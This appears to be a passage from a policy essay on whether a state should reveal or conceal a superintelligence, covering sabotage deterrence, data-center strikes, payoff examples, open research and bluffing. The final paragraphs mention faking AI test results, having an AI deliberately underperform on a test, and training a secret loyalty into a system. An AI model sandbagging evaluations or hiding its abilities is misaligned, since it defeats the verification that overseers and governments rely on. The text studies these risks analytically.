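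Their advice depends on whether the owner has a substitute for the ability and whether the rival could easily counter it. In the early 1980s, the United States allegedly had a program called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems. The Americans kept it secret because they had no substitute and the Soviets could fix the weaknesses it used. But in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, they released intercepted radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about it. They had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive change of procedures. A later article, Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal an ability when they have a substitute and the rival can't easily counter it.

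A government may also be able to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real, and apparently fed them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes stealth aircraft among its case studies. War on the Rocks has published the argument that such revelations can make a rival doubt its own weapons and waste money on the wrong ones. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in use because nobody has practiced with it under realistic conditions.

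For a superintelligence, the answer would depend on which ability the owner proves. A list of software flaws it has found is like CANOPY WING, since a rival can repair its software as soon as it sees the list. A rival can't counter general research skill in the same way. The owner could therefore prove that skill with theorems and keep the flaws secret, and a zero-knowledge proof would hide the method better than the Pentagon's false clues did. However, a rival that can't counter the ability may decide to build the same thing. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses this risk that a revealed technology will spread. A rival that can't catch up might consider destroying the original.

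### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into an unbeatable advantage. If necessary, it would carry out the threat, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

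The threat of sabotage works only if each state can tell when its rival is close to building a superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is harder than supporters of the threat acknowledge. A state that can see only the outside of a data center may bomb one that is training an ordinary chatbot, or do nothing until its rival's superintelligence is finished.

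Poor observation also makes a cautious state act earlier. Suppose its estimates of the time a rival still needs are typically wrong by six months in either direction, with the errors following a bell curve. To be 95 percent sure of acting in time, it must act when its estimate falls to about ten months. If the typical error were only one month, it could wait until the estimate fell below two months. Better evidence would give diplomats about eight more months to find an alternative to sabotage.

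The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, raised further objections in *Refining MAIM*. The red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and sabotage might not stop a project for long, which makes the threat less believable. With such high stakes and so much uncertainty, either side's calculation could also change suddenly. MIRI still agreed with the premise that states can't be expected to do nothing.

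Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) built on that shared point in their reply to the critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the practical task is to add measures that keep the threats stable. The original paper had suggested an agreed ladder of escalation, data centers away from cities, and transparency into what the data centers were doing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments would simply ignore a rival's superintelligence, but a weaker one to Arnold, because he thinks the transparency it relies on is missing, and most of the tools for providing it are still only designs.

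*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, contains opposing views on whether clearer information would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone else is, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. Both could be right, since a convincing proof could end the uncertainty and also make everyone else hurry.

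Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. He sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These can conflict, since hiding a data center protects it but makes a rival harder to reassure. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, which may be impossible after a cyberattack or sabotage.

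### Planning for strikes

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, urged the US government to prepare for the possibility that China will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), he recommends that officials rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China succeeds.

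*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on how a state that had fallen behind might respond. It could try to sabotage its rival's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said that striking data centers for what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness".

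The rest of *Superpowers and AGI* gives reasons to hesitate. Stokes divides the future into phases, such as when one state is close to building the technology or already has it, but warns that these may blur if the technology arrives gradually or unseen. He also doubts that it would automatically bring dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. A government following his plan might therefore have to decide whether to go to war without knowing whether the system existed or how much it mattered. Stokes wants the government to develop a better way to track the inputs to such systems and their performance, which would be useful whatever it decided about strikes.

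### What is a small lead worth?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, discussed these incentives as early as 2009 in the conference paper *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*. If machines could rapidly design better machines, a small lead might become overwhelming, which would give states a strong reason to race and to cheat on any agreement. But the danger of a machine nobody could control would also give them a reason to cooperate.

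A simple example shows how a rival's incentive to attack can depend on whether the leader's advantage lasts. Imagine that two countries are dividing 100 points of future wealth and security. One has a secret superintelligence and the other is slightly behind. If the lead lasts, the leader ends up with 90 points and the follower with 10. If the follower soon catches up, they end up with 55 and 45. The follower can strike the leader's data centers. A strike has a 50 percent chance of making the two equal, at 50 points each, but each country loses 15 points whether or not it works.

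| Points for leader and follower | Lasting lead | Temporary lead |
|---|---|---|
| The follower doesn't strike | 90 and 10 | 55 and 45 |
| The follower strikes | 55 and 15 | 37.5 and 32.5 |

If the lead is lasting, a follower that learns of it in time will strike, because it gets 15 points from striking and only 10 from holding back. The leader would therefore rather stay hidden. If it has a 60 percent chance of escaping notice until a strike is no longer possible, silence is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 55, or 76 points. The follower gains from verified disclosure only if it comes while a strike can still work. After that, the leader can safely prove what it has and demand concessions.

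A deal that split the points 80 to 20 would give the leader more than silence does and the follower more than a strike does. But the leader would have to keep its promise even after it became strong enough to break it. Better monitoring would improve the follower's position. If the leader were certain to be caught, silence would be worth only 55 points to the leader, which should then accept a deal that gave it 60.

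If the lead is temporary and the follower knows it, the follower has no reason to strike, since a strike would reduce its 45 points to 32.5. But with these numbers, a follower that is unsure will strike if it thinks the chance of a lasting lead is above about 71 percent. A leader facing that much suspicion does much better by proving that its lead is small. Even if disclosure helps the follower catch up and the leader loses 2.5 points, the leader keeps 52.5, compared with 37.5 after a strike. A leader facing little suspicion does slightly better by saying nothing.

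The disclosure that would calm the follower is the hardest to verify. The leader would have to show that its system is no stronger than it appears and that it has no better one elsewhere. Tests can establish only a minimum level of ability, so a successful demonstration could push the follower's suspicion above 71 percent.

If a strike did the follower more than 20 points of harm, it wouldn't strike even against a lasting lead. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He reasons that an attacker could never fully test a plan to destroy all of an opponent's weapons, and that the opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. A nuclear-armed follower could therefore still deter an invasion, which would raise its share above 10 points, and striking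 a nuclear-armed leader could do the follower far more than 15 points of harm. If the follower's government accepts Fearon's argument, both effects make waiting more attractive.

### Opening all the research

*Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes removing the secret altogether. The United States and China would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country would also be able to destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own by doing so, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. In the example above, openness would make a lasting lead temporary, and the threat to the chips would help enforce the deal.

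Cotra, who has had to rely on companies' answers to a questionnaire, thinks openness would make compliance almost trivial to check. Outsiders could look for themselves, and researchers at rival companies would have the knowledge and motive to object. Companies would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a system that armies or governments depended on. But the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead over China. Cotra also notes that if AI improves at an accelerating rate, a small lead can quickly become overwhelming, so the leader would have the most to lose from openness when it matters most.

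The scenario shows how open research could spread dangerous methods. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work, and people all over the world notice at once. In the scenario's words, publication would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. American regulators want the method banned, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents argue before agreeing to ban it. The ban can stop companies that the inspectors are watching, but a hidden group could still use what it has read. How much that matters depends on how many chips the group has hidden.

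*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes this passage and objects that the countries have no agreed way to settle such disputes short of destroying each other's chips. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a vote by a panel of experts who disagree. A country could also threaten to destroy chips for other reasons. If its economy depended less on AI than others did, it might gain from destroying everyone's chips.

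The same critic doubts that China would accept such an intrusive deal, since China may not expect to fall behind. A defender of the scenario replied that the party falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States might want one instead. That fits the example, in which a follower facing a lasting lead would accept anything above 15 points, while its well-hidden rival would hold out for more than 76. The best time to agree may therefore be before either country knows which will lead.

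Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think civilian and military AI are too entangled for ordinary arms control, because checking one would expose the other. They propose a narrower measure, in which a cartel of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry recognizable marks or run on distinct hardware. This would expose far less research, but a state hiding a superintelligence would have a strong reason to leave off the mark.

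### Bluffing

If having a superintelligence can win a state concessions, so can falsely claiming to have one, as long as others believe it. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of the missiles, and a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that Washington knew. Khrushchev's bluff was meant to intimidate the United States, but by then the scare had helped build support for a large American missile program.

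Demonstrations can also be bluffs. Mahnken also studies the Homing Overlay Experiment, American tests of a missile interceptor in 1983 and 1984. The Pentagon had planned to set off explosives in the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would record a hit. Government auditors later concluded that in the early tests the interceptor had missed by too much for the trick to work, and that the Pentagon had dropped the plan before the successful test. An AI developer could similarly fake a result by having human experts secretly correct its model's answers.

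Whether bluffing is worthwhile depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a bluffer gains 10 points if the bluff succeeds and loses 20 if it is exposed. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the bluffer expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 points. If verification raises that chance to 90 percent, the bluffer expects to lose 17. The bluffer breaks even when the chance of exposure is one in three, so even a fairly unreliable test can discourage bluffing.

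The prospect of a test discourages bluffing, which makes honest claims more believable before anyone has tested them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have a superintelligence and announce it. If half of the other 900 bluff, 100 of the 550 claims are true, or 18 percent. If the prospect of a test reduces the number of bluffers to 18, the figure rises to 85 percent. A developer that makes the claim and then refuses a test will look suspicious, although it may only be afraid of theft.

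Verification is much better at catching a developer that exaggerates its AI's abilities than one that hides them. A developer that fears sabotage would rather seem weak, and it can have its AI deliberately underperform on a test or submit an older model. It might admit to having a superintelligence only after copying the weights to several secret sites, when bombing its data center would no longer destroy the system.
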